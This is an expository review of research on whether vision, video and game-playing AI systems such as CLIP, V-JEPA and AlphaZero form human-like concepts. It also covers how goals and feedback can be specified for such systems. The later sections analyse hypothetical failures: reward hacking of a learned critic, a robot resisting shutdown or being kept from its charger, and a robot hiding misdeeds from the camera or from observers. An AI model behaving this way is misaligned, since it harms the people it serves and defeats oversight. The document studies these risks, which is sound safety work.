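Training with labels made almost no difference on the usual measure but a large difference on the stricter test. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that a network can form broad categories without linguistic information but needs it to match people's finer distinctions. When they used software to cluster each network's representations of the pictures, networks trained without labels, such as SimCLR, matched the broad human categories almost as well as label-trained networks did.

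The gap on the stricter test probably exaggerates the effect of language, because the search for a pairing tends to succeed or fail as a whole. If it turns one map upside down, nearly every pair is wrong, even if the maps are very similar. Several networks trained with labels or captions also scored at chance when the software kept the pairing that fitted best. However, the gap remained when the researchers picked the most accurate of the 500 pairings the software tried. Most networks trained with labels or captions then paired about 10% of objects correctly, while the best network trained without them paired only 1.46%.

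The study also didn't include DINOv1 or DINOv2, which came closest to people among the smaller networks in the previous comparison. So its result applies to SimCLR and a few others, not to every way of learning from pictures alone.

ImageNet's labels record how people sorted images, not sentences or descriptions, so the experiment can't show what language itself adds. A system learning from video could get similar information without words, for example from a person who corrects it whenever it puts something in the wrong cupboard.

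It is harder to tell whether captions add anything beyond labels. In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three networks with the same design against three sets of human similarity judgments. MoCo, trained only on pictures, matched the judgments least. A ResNet trained with labels matched them better, and CLIP, trained with captions, matched them best. They found that MoCo relied mainly on appearance and that CLIP relied most heavily on meaning. But CLIP was also trained on many more pictures, which might explain part of its lead.

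### Comparing networks with brains

Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a team led by Wang compared a CLIP-style network with one that had learned from the same 15 million pictures without captions. Matching the pictures reduced the advantage of captions in predicting activity in the visual cortex. The remaining advantage was mainly in areas that respond to bodies and faces, perhaps because captions often describe what people are doing.

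Such studies usually measure a *brain score*, or how well a weighted sum of the network's numbers predicts brain activity, as in the tests of the Zero-shot World Model. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) calculated brain scores for DINOv3 at different stages of its training.

DINOv3 learned from pictures without captions, yet its layers came to follow the order in which the brain responds to a picture. Half of this match had developed after about 0.7% of training. The model took longer to match areas further from the first visual area, with a correlation of 0.91 between distance and training time. Larger versions matched the higher areas better. A version trained on photographs of everyday human surroundings predicted activity in both the first visual area and an area in the frontal lobe better than versions trained on satellite images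 or pictures of cells.

This gives some support to the convergence view, because the network was not trained to imitate a brain. But the effect of the training pictures also supports the objection that such a resemblance arises partly because people selected the data and it shows the world at a human scale.

Like a probe, the fitted sum can't show that the network itself draws the same boundaries as people. Longer lists of numbers also make a good fit easier. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies of language models and found that most of the evidence supported convergence with the brain. In one of those studies, however, larger models' advantage shrank or even reversed when the researchers compared them with untrained models whose lists were just as long. Larger versions of DINOv3 also have longer lists, which could explain some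 of their advantage.

Chen and colleagues studied how language affects human vision by comparing the three networks with brain scans of people looking at pictures. They based the comparison on similarities between pictures instead of a fitted sum. CLIP explained some activity in the visual cortex that the other two networks did not, mainly on the left side, where most people process language. The effect was about as strong in deaf people who had used sign language from early in life as in hearing people, so it does not depend on speech.

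They then examined 33 people who had had a stroke. In patients with more damage to the connection between the visual cortex and a left-hemisphere language area, CLIP matched activity in the visual cortex less well and MoCo matched it better. Strokes aren't randomly assigned, so other effects of the damage might be responsible. But if language does shape how adults see objects, that explains part of the gap between them and networks trained without language. Those networks might then be more like infants who can't yet talk than like the adults who answered the THINGS questions.

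### Images that only the network recognises

The studies described so far used ordinary photographs. A *model metamer* tests more directly which images a network treats as alike. To make one, researchers choose a photograph and a layer of the network, then use software to adjust the pixels of an artificial image until that layer responds to both in nearly the same way. Later layers then respond to both in nearly the same way too. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, people should also recognise the artificial image.

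*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Feather and colleagues tried this in 2023 with more than a dozen vision networks and 16 categories of object. People could still recognise some of the images that matched early layers. Images that matched deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guess what they showed. People could also no longer make out the words in sounds that matched deep layers.

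This is strong evidence that these networks' categories don't have the same boundaries as ours. The mismatch appears in networks trained with human labels and in those trained without them. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to pictures altered to mislead it, reduced the mismatch most but did not eliminate it.

Metamers also count against the idea that networks share a representation. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that other networks, like people, fail to recognise one network's deep metamers, so they reveal the problem about as well as people do. Each network seems to ignore its own particular set of differences between images. Feather and colleagues suspected that better training could remove these peculiarities completely.

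Later work suggests that the method is also partly responsible. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search to find images that a network treats as equivalent. Its images for deep layers differed more from the original photograph than metamers do, yet other networks recognised them far more often. So a network may ignore many changes that people would also ignore, along with some that turn a picture into noise. The usual method happens to find the second kind. The comparison tested only networks, so it doesn't show how well people would recognise the images.

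A household robot is unlikely to come across a metamer by accident, so it may sort the things in an ordinary kitchen much as we do. The danger is greater when it searches for the plan that scores best by its own concept, as in the example of the blanket over the toddler.

### Clips of people together

Almost everything above concerns still pictures of objects. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, extended the odd-one-out task to video. They used 250 three-second clips of two people doing something together. They showed participants three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out, based on what the people were doing, and collected 49,484 answers from 245 participants.

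The researchers used 50 of the clips to measure how much of the variation in people's similarity judgments each system explained. Because people's answers vary, no system could be expected to explain more than 21.3%. A language model that received only a one-sentence caption of each clip explained 13.4%. The best video network, X3D-M, explained 12.4%, but it had learned from human labels for actions. A small version of V-JEPA 2.1, which had learned without labels or text, explained 5.8%. It picked the same odd one out as people 57.6% of the time, compared with 70.4% for the language model that received captions.

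Garcia and Isik then adjusted fewer than 2% of the weights in several video networks, using people's answers about the other 200 clips. The small V-JEPA 2.1 rose to 16.5% and a larger V-JEPA 2 to 17.2%, both higher than the captions' score. Using similarities between captions instead of human answers gave only 12.3%, so the network learned something from the human answers that the captions left out.

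The gain also carried over to animations of two interacting geometric shapes, with no faces or bodies. A probe on the adjusted V-JEPA 2.1 classified 81% of these correctly, up from 55% before the adjustment. Agreement among people was about 83%. The improvement makes it unlikely that the network had only learned what hugs and handshakes look like. Garcia and Isik conclude that the original network already held much of the social information but did not organise clips by it.

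*Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence for video more generally. People had rated how similar pairs of videos were in their actions, objects, locations and so on. VideoMAEv2 matched these ratings better when the researchers kept only 42% of the numbers in its representation. They chose which numbers to keep without using human ratings, but they relied on programs that generate video from text, so language had some influence on the choice.

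These results fit the partial-overlap view, but they are weak evidence for its main claim, that the match is worse for social concepts than for physical ones. Networks without language also fall short of people on broad categories of objects, and no network here was tested on both kinds of concept. Garcia and Isik recruited all their participants through one American university, so people elsewhere might group the clips differently.

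The clips also show only what is visible in three seconds. None of these studies tests whether a network trained without text has the concept of a promise, ownership or consent, or an evaluative concept such as harm or fairness. The closest measure is Garcia and Isik's set of ratings of how positive or negative an interaction looks, which a probe could predict better after the adjustment. But a visitor who smiles while taking a pan would look just as pleasant whether or not they had permission.

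## What systems learn by acting instead of watching

Most of the networks described so far learned from recordings, so they could not affect the recorded events. A system that acts can try things and observe the results. Engineers can also train it on *reward*, a number that measures how well it has done. Both differences could change which concepts it learns.

### A room with changing walls

Suppose a robot moves around a room divided into a three-by-three grid of squares. It can step up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it bumps into a wall. A charger is in the top right corner, and the run ends when the robot gets there. The walls change colour at every step, from red to green to blue and back to red. Until it reaches the charger, the robot can be on any of eight squares with the walls in any of three colours, which makes 24 situations.

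A watcher that learns to predict the next picture of the room has to distinguish all 24. It can predict that the walls will turn green only if it represents that they are red now, and it has to represent which square the robot is on to predict where the robot could go next.

An agent trained on reward needs less. Say it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, and every extra step makes the reward worth 10% less. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and then continuing as well as possible, is

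$$Q^*(s,a) = 0.9^{\,d(s,a)}$$

where *d* is the number of steps the robot still needs after the action. The colour of the walls has no effect on *d*, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

| Learner | What it has to represent | Situations it has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher that predicts the next picture | The robot's square and the wall colour | 24 |
| Agent that works out the value of every move | The robot's square | 8 |
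| Agent that needs only one good move | Whether the robot is in the right-hand column | 2 |

The last agent needs only two situations because it can always take the shortest route by going up in the right-hand column and right everywhere else.

The difference can be larger when a network has limited capacity. Suppose the room has two chargers, only one of which works at a time, and a small light shows which. The walls fill 4,000 pixels of each picture and the light fills four. If a network has room to store only the wall colour or the state of the light, it will keep the wall colour when trained on pixel errors and the light when trained on reward. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the general point that a representation can be good enough to predict observations and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing an action.

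Reward could therefore make a system's concepts more or less like ours. Our concepts serve our needs, and a robot that loses reward whenever someone gets burned would benefit from representing heat, even if heat barely shows in the picture. But the agent with two situations has no concept of colour and hardly any of place. It would need to represent the squares again if the charger kept moving to new corners, and the colour of the walls if the charger worked only while they were red. An agent with many different goals needs much of the information that a system keeps when it learns by watching, which fits Huh and colleagues' argument that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few.

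Acting also provides evidence about causes. Suppose cooks step back when they hear oil start to crackle. In silent footage, oil then often splashes just after a cook steps back, so a watcher can use the step to predict the splash. A robot that steps back at random moments will find that splashes are no more common afterwards. In the notation of causal inference,

$$P(\text{splash} \mid \text{step back}) > P(\text{splash} \mid do(\text{step back}))$$

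where *do* marks an action that the robot chose independently of the oil. Kim notes that footage alone does not determine what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A watcher may still learn a lot about causes, because people in videos try many things, but it has to wait for somebody to pull the locked drawer.

### Human chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero is the best-studied capable system that learned by acting, without human games or text. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and a network with random weights, and it learned by playing against itself. For each position, the network estimates the result of the game and gives every possible move a probability. A search program uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. Training then adjusts the network to predict the final result and the moves that the search favoured. AlphaZero became stronger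 than any human player.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed this network for human concepts over a million training steps. They took some concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a chess program that relies on human knowledge, and wrote 116 more themselves. These ranged from simple facts, such as whether a player is in check, to measures of how freely the pieces can move. For most concepts, they trained a linear probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points in training.

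For concepts that come in degrees, they scored the probes by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where *c* is the concept's true value in a position, $\hat{c}$ the probe's estimate and $\bar{c}$ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. For comparison, they also ran the probes on the raw board and on the untrained network.

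Many human concepts became decodable. A longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that the score for Stockfish's overall judgement of a position rose above 0.75 after 64,000 steps. Probes could also detect whether a player could capture the queen or could be checkmated in one move. The preprint also examined which human concepts best predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result, and when.

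| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| From about 16,000 | Material (the value of the pieces on each side) starts to predict AlphaZero's estimate |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility do too, and probes for many concepts improve quickly |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopts standard opening moves |
| After about 128,000 | The weights of the pieces approach the values that beginners learn |

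Some concepts hardly appeared. For example, the probes did badly on the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a player's bishop, and most of the other failures also involved pawns. This may be due to the method, because the probes could use only a small part of the network's numbers. That makes it harder to detect concepts that depend on many pieces at once, and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

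For other concepts, the match improved and then got worse. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate as AlphaZero learned, then less accurate as it became stronger. This looks like an example of the possibility raised earlier, that a more capable system stops using human approximations. However, AlphaZero may still represent threats and have changed only how much weight it gives them. Stockfish's measure combines the threats on the board with its engineers' judgement of how serious each one is, and probes could still detect particular threats, such as one to the queen.

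AlphaZero's closest equivalent to Stockfish's concept of "who is winning" matched it in most positions and differed where the two programs' methods differ. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall judgement made its largest errors. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before scoring the position, so its formula doesn't have to allow for them.

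Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether AlphaZero uses human concepts to choose moves. They took puzzles that human experts had grouped by strategic theme, found a direction in the network's latent space for each theme, and shifted its representation along that direction. AlphaZero then solved more of that theme's puzzles, especially when the direction had separated the theme's positions well. This is evidence that some human concepts affect AlphaZero's choice of moves, as well as being decodable from its representations.

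AlphaZero developed concepts in nearly the same way when it was trained again from a different random start. Its move preferences varied more. At one point in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, while the other two strongly preferred a different reply. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so the runs could favor different moves and still develop similar concepts of what matters for winning.

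### What the grandmasters learned

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can teach to someone else, who can then use it to solve a new task.

1. They collect positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, prefer different moves. These positions probably require something that AlphaZero learned late.
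2. For each position, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with others that it rejected. They look for a direction *v* in the latent space that favours the chosen continuation at every step *t*, so that $v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$. Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's representations of the chosen and the rejected continuation. The software prefers directions that use few of the network's numbers.
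3. They train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the direction. They keep the direction only if this student improves on new positions of the same kind, and improves more than a student trained on random positions.
4. They keep only directions that they can reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

According to the preprint, the teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain.

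Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the best players in the world. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The preprint gives their scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

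| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

This suggests that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts from a handful of examples. The evidence is thin, though. The last player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Unlike the AI students, the grandmasters also had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of their gain may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

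The concepts are hard to put into words. In one position, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the idea only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. Another concept, which one grandmaster failed to learn, involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

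Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which influence the moves they consider. AlphaZero has no such rules and gives less weight to material. Its concepts seem closer to snow for Wentworth's islanders than to thoughts that no person could have. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network could learn, which biases the experiment toward that result. Many of the discarded candidates may have been noise or applied to a single position, and others may have been real concepts that are hard to teach. We can't tell from the experiment how many there were of each.

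### Why chess is an easy case

The two chess projects support the convergence view, because a system with no human examples developed concepts that match many of ours. They also support a mild version of the divergence view, since a stronger system later formed concepts that the best human players lacked. They offer much less evidence about the partial-overlap view, because chess involves no promises or ownership.

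One human chess concept, "difficult for a person", does depend on the people playing. Human players need it when a game is heading for a draw and they choose a complicated move in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and assumes the best reply, so it doesn't need the concept. "Difficult for a person" is close to Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept, "easy to understand". Probing AlphaZero for "difficult for a person" would be a good test of his claim, but neither project did this.

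Chess makes convergence unusually easy. AlphaZero receives the board as a stack of grids, with a separate grid for each kind of piece on each side, so it never has to discover that knights and bishops are different pieces. A system watching a chess game on video would have to work that out from pixels. The rules also fix what each move does, and neither player has hidden information. AlphaZero and human players therefore divide the game into the same parts, which is one of the assumptions in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem.

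Human players and AlphaZero also have the same goal. People developed ideas like king safety because these helped them win, and AlphaZero was rewarded for winning. In a kitchen, engineers have to choose the reward, and it will probably cover only part of what people care about there. The absence of human concepts in AlphaZero would have been a serious problem for the convergence view, but their presence is weaker evidence that a system trained in a kitchen would learn human concepts too.

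### Hands and objects in first-person video

A system working in a kitchen first has to learn what actions do to objects. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (October 2026) tested how far first-person video helps with this. They trained versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 on 300 to 30,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Over 14,000 people had recorded themselves doing manual tasks, such as folding clothes and rolling dough.

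The model receives one frame, a written description and the recorded movements of the camera, arms and fingers. It then generates the next 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video. Because it already knows how the hands will move, the main difficulty is to predict what they will do to the objects. Dong and colleagues tested this on 150 clips of other people in other places. They marked the region *A* that a hand or object covers in the generated video and the region *B* that it covers in the real one, and calculated the overlap:

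$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A perfect prediction would score 1 if the software marked regions without error, but its errors limited the highest measurable score to about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

More video improved both scores, but the models predicted hands much better than objects. To test whether difficulty predicting hands was limiting the object predictions, Dong and colleagues also gave the model a drawing of the hand and arm bones for each frame. With the drawings, the model predicted hands as well after 300 hours of video as the ordinary version did after about 15,000 hours. The table gives results for the version with the drawings.

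| | Hands | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 hours | 0.779 | 0.513 |
| Estimated limit with more video | 0.800 | 0.565 |
| Highest measurable score | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Going from 300 to 30,000 hours raised the object score by only 0.09, and a model four times as large raised the estimated limit for objects by just 0.034. If the two regions are equally large, a score of 0.565 means they share about 72% of their area. The clips last less than two seconds, yet some of the errors are basic. In one generated video, a hand goes up but the spoon it should be lifting stays behind. In others, a stiff board stretches, and a cucumber disappears after the hand moves away from it.

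Part of the problem may be the same as with the wall colour, since the objects are often small. Dong and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to moving regions near the hands during training, so the model could no longer fill them in by copying what was around them. This raised the object score after 30,000 hours from 0.527 to 0.546. Counting errors in those regions more heavily made almost no difference. The size of objects in the picture therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

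Dong and colleagues suggest that much of the necessary information is missing from the video. Nobody can see exactly how heavy or slippery an object is from one frame, and the hand hides the place where it touches the object. Someone who picks up the object feels its weight and whether it is slipping. Unlike a robot with only a camera, a robot with sensors in its fingers would get some of this information too.

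The study is limited as evidence about concepts. Cosmos 3 had already learned from text, and a model could represent a spoon as one solid object but still draw it in the wrong place. The method also can't test V-JEPA, which doesn't generate pictures. The models received movements as input but never chose them or earned rewards, so they were still watching rather than acting.

### A robot's body and the people around it

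Dong and colleagues didn't compare their models' representations with human judgements, and Li, Ma and colleagues compared their world models only with each other. V-JEPA 2-AC also can't show whether robot actions make an encoder's groupings more like human ones, because its encoder stayed frozen.

Acting should help most with concepts about how things respond to handling, such as "heavy", "stuck" or "attached". A person and a robot who pull at the same drawer will both find out whether it is stuck. Other concepts depend on the body that does the handling. A robot with steel fingers can pick up a hot pan without harm, so its own experience gives it no reason to separate hot pans from cold ones. It would have to learn that difference by watching what happens to people, or from a reward that takes people's burns into account.

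For social concepts, the useful evidence comes from other people's reactions. With the camera in the shared kitchen, it took a week to find out whether a pan came back. A robot that picks up the pan while its owner is in the room may hear an objection within seconds, and it can try again with another pan or another person. According to the argument from use, this kind of correction is essential. But the owner can object only to what she notices. If the robot loses reward only when someone objects, it has an incentive to distinguish between taking things in front of people and taking them when nobody is there, which is different from distinguishing between taking them with and without permission.

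## What the answer changes for setting goals and giving feedback

People can tell a chatbot what they want in words. A system trained on video without text can't interpret the instruction "keep the child safe", so its engineers have to express the goal in some other way. The system then measures success using its own representation, which may not group situations the way its owner does.

### A photograph as a goal

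V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of Meta's video model that controls a robot arm, receives its goal as a photograph. Assran and colleagues describe how it chooses a movement:

1. The encoder turns the goal photograph and the current camera picture into representations. Each has 1,408 numbers for every one of 256 patches, or 360,448 in total.
2. The software draws 800 possible actions at random. An action consists of seven numbers, which determine how far the gripper moves and turns and how far it opens or closes.
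3. The predictor computes a representation of the scene that would follow each action.
4. The software measures how far each predicted scene is from the goal, keeps the closest ones and draws new actions similar to them. It does this ten times.
5. The arm carries out the resulting action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

In step 4, the software looks for the action *a* that minimises

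$$\lVert P(a;\, s,\, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

where *P* is the predictor, *s* the position of the arm, *z* the representation of the current picture and $z_{\text{goal}}$ that of the photograph. The software can also plan several actions ahead, in which case the arm carries out only the first before the software plans again.

The search took 16 seconds per action. In one test, the movement that gave the smallest distance was in the right direction but only about half as long as it should have been. Replanning after every step can correct such errors. One photograph wasn't enough for picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, so the researchers divided the task into parts themselves and supplied three photographs: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place.

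This only requires the distance to shrink as the scene becomes more like the photograph, so the robot doesn't need our concept of a cup. For goals that a camera can show completely, it may hardly matter whether a video learner shares our concepts.

But a photograph doesn't show which of its features matter. Suppose the owner photographs a mug on a shelf above an empty worktop. The next day the mug is in the sink, and her child's drawing is on the worktop. The mug on the shelf covers 6 of the 256 patches, and the drawing covers 20. If every patch that differs from the photograph adds the same amount to the distance, the robot reduces that distance more than three times as much by sweeping the drawing onto the floor as by putting the mug back. Real patches don't all count equally, but their weights depend on the encoder rather than on what the owner cares about.

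A photograph also can't show whose mug it is or whether the milk is still good. It captures a single moment, while a goal like "keep the child safe" applies to a whole afternoon and a huge number of scenes, most of which nobody has photographed.

The owner could take many pictures in which the mug is on the shelf and everything else varies, and let the software work out what they have in common. The robot would then be learning a concept from examples, so the result would depend on how its representation generalises. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting such models to language models so that people can state goals in words. But the word "safe" would help only if the robot's world model contained something that the word could refer to.

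### Costs that engineers build in

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a more general way to set goals. Future systems would have an *intrinsic cost* module that calculates a single number measuring how bad a current or predicted situation is. The system would plan to keep this number low in the long run. Engineers would write the module, and training could not change it, to keep the system from drifting into bad behaviour. A second module, the *critic*, would learn to predict future costs.

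The costs that LeCun lists include physical ones, such as extreme heat or a low battery, and social ones. Praise from people or joy in people nearby would lower the cost, and their pain would raise it. No sensor measures joy the way one measures a battery's charge, so engineers would need a program that recognises it from what the world model provides.

Byrnes, whose work on human social drives came up earlier, argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write the social part of the cost module. LeCun's paper describes it in only a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in the details. In his version, people would look at frames from the robot's camera and rate them from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. Engineers would combine the ratings into one score, train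 a network to predict it, and freeze that network inside the cost module.

Byrnes expects errors from both the frozen network, which has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic, which has to evaluate plans unlike any the system has tried. As with the blanket over the toddler, a search for plans with good scores will tend to find the ones that the network or the critic scores wrongly. For example, the system might find that films of happy people improve its score, and then edit a film until it scores better than any real person does.

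If the robot had our concept of joy, engineers could link the score to that concept instead of to how a frame looks. The film would then have no effect, because the robot would know that it was alone in the room. But Byrnes also describes an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, and they thank it. A system could be right that these people feel joy and still be doing something terrible to them. However well the system understood joy, engineers would have to include more of what people want in the score.

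Byrnes also worries about penalizing a robot for physical states such as a low battery, which gives it a reason to stop people from keeping it away from the charger. Removing the penalty wouldn't be enough, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off.

LeCun has argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly traces values to the need of living things to maintain themselves, and concludes that AI systems, which have no such need, don't value survival or growth at the expense of others. This doesn't answer Byrnes, whose argument requires no such drive. A robot whose goal is to watch a child has a reason to stay on, because it can't watch the child when it's switched off. LeCun's design would also deliberately add something like hunger.

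The same paper argues that human values are mostly implicit and that they evolved at different times for different situations, so no single function can calculate them all. This is a problem for LeCun because his module has to reduce everything to one number.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's design. To stop the planner from exploiting the critic's errors, it recommends relying on scientific models, including models of psychology and ethics, instead of intuitive guesses. People and AI systems would continually compare these models and deal with disagreements. It describes these measures as responses to the problem rather than solutions. They would also work only if people could understand the system's model of psychology, so they assume much of what the convergence view claims.

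### Wanting things that nobody observes

A mother wants her child to be safe, and she wouldn't be satisfied with video in which the child only looks safe. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues from cases like this that human values mostly concern things people infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. To help someone get what she values, an AI system has to work out which things in the world her concepts refer to, or "point" to.

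Let Λ be whether the child is safe, *u* how much the mother values that, and *x* what she sees. She wants $u(\Lambda)$ to be high, but her feedback can depend only on her estimate:

$$E[\,u(\Lambda) \mid x\,]$$

A robot can raise this estimate by making the child safer or by changing what the rater sees. If she gives low ratings to clips from the kitchen camera that show burns, the robot may learn to prevent burns or to keep them out of the camera's view.

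In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a remote country, and asks her to rank the worlds. If no picture shows the genocide, she ranks that world as highly as the others. If one picture shows mass graves on the news, she ranks it low, but the AI may conclude that she dislikes such news. She could rank the AI's actions instead, but then she would have to predict their consequences. Some actions might not fit her concepts, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have made sense to people before modern science.

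Observing what people do isn't enough to learn everything they value either. Someone can care about the happiness of strangers she can never affect, so her behaviour contains no evidence of it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx calls the broader difficulty the *value generalization problem*. People care about far more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

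Wentworth argues that a better world model wouldn't solve the pointers problem. If the AI relies on the mother's model of the world, it inherits her mistakes, but if it relies on its own, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to her concepts. Someone may also care about things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. The theorem about natural latents helps in some cases, because a rule for translating her concept exists if that concept is a natural latent and the theorem's assumptions hold. People could also ask the robot whether the child is safe, but they would first have to train it to answer truthfully (discussed in the next section).

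### When the system changes its ontology

A goal can also lose its meaning after someone has specified it correctly. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an imagined system that knows only classical physics and must keep a room at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by how atoms move. The system then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so the definition no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

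The designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the sensors stay the same. But then the system might manipulate its sensors. De Blanc instead looks for a mapping φ from the new model to the old one. If *U* is the old goal, the new one is

$$U'(\text{new state}) = U(\varphi(\text{new state}))$$

He tries this on a robot in a corridor. The robot's model of the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that there are five squares. A program searches for two mappings, one in each direction between the old model and the new one, that let the robot predict the results of its moves in either model by translating into the other and back.

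The table shows the best mapping from ten runs. De Blanc gives the result for the right end. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal.

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
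| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The robot still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the third of four squares, it would now go to the fourth of five. That is a reasonable choice, but the old goal doesn't show whether the designers meant the square next to the right end or the third from the left.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy case because the robot can see when it is at either end. The mapping uses only how states respond to actions and how they look, so it couldn't distinguish a borrowed pan from a stolen one if the two looked and behaved alike.

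A milder crisis can occur whenever engineers retrain a video learner's encoder. Suppose they found a direction in the old latent space that meant "child near something hot" and built it into the robot's cost function. The new encoder arranges its numbers differently, so the old direction no longer means anything. The engineers could still use a goal photograph or a set of labelled clips, because the new encoder can process them.

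If different encoders converge, engineers might be able to translate the direction instead. Murphy and Brostow's rotations translated directions well between language models but much less well between language models and image classifiers. A rotation that kept only the broad category might turn "child near something hot" into "person in a kitchen".

### Twenty clips of a spill

Suppose the owner wants the robot to tell her about spills. She labels 20 clips, 10 with a spill and 10 without. In every spill clip, liquid has escaped from its container and someone reaches for a cloth. Neither happens in the other clips. The robot's representation has a number for each of these two features, and each one fits the labels perfectly.

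Let $f_1$ be 1 if liquid has escaped and 0 if not, and let $f_2$ be 1 if someone reaches for a cloth and 0 if not. The representation stores them as $a f_1$ and $b f_2$, where *a* and *b* are how strongly the encoder registers each feature. An engineer trains a readout to give 1 for a spill and 0 otherwise. If the readout is a weighted sum and ordinary training starts from zero weights, it ends with the smallest weights that fit, and the score for a new clip is

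$$\frac{a^2 f_1 + b^2 f_2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

The table shows what happens with two new clips when one feature is three times as strong as the other.

| New clip | Escaped liquid is stronger (*a* = 3, *b* = 1) | Cloth is stronger (*a* = 1, *b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The dishwasher leaks and nobody notices | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Someone takes a cloth to dry a plate | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With the same 20 labels, one robot reports the leak and the other reports the plate. More clips of the same kind wouldn't change either score, as with "green" and "grue".

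A single clip of the leak with the label "spill" would correct both robots, since only the first feature fits all 21 labels. But the owner is unlikely to think of filming it if she doesn't know that the robot responds to cloths. And if the encoder doesn't register escaped liquid, so that *a* is 0, no number of labels will teach the readout to recognise the leak.

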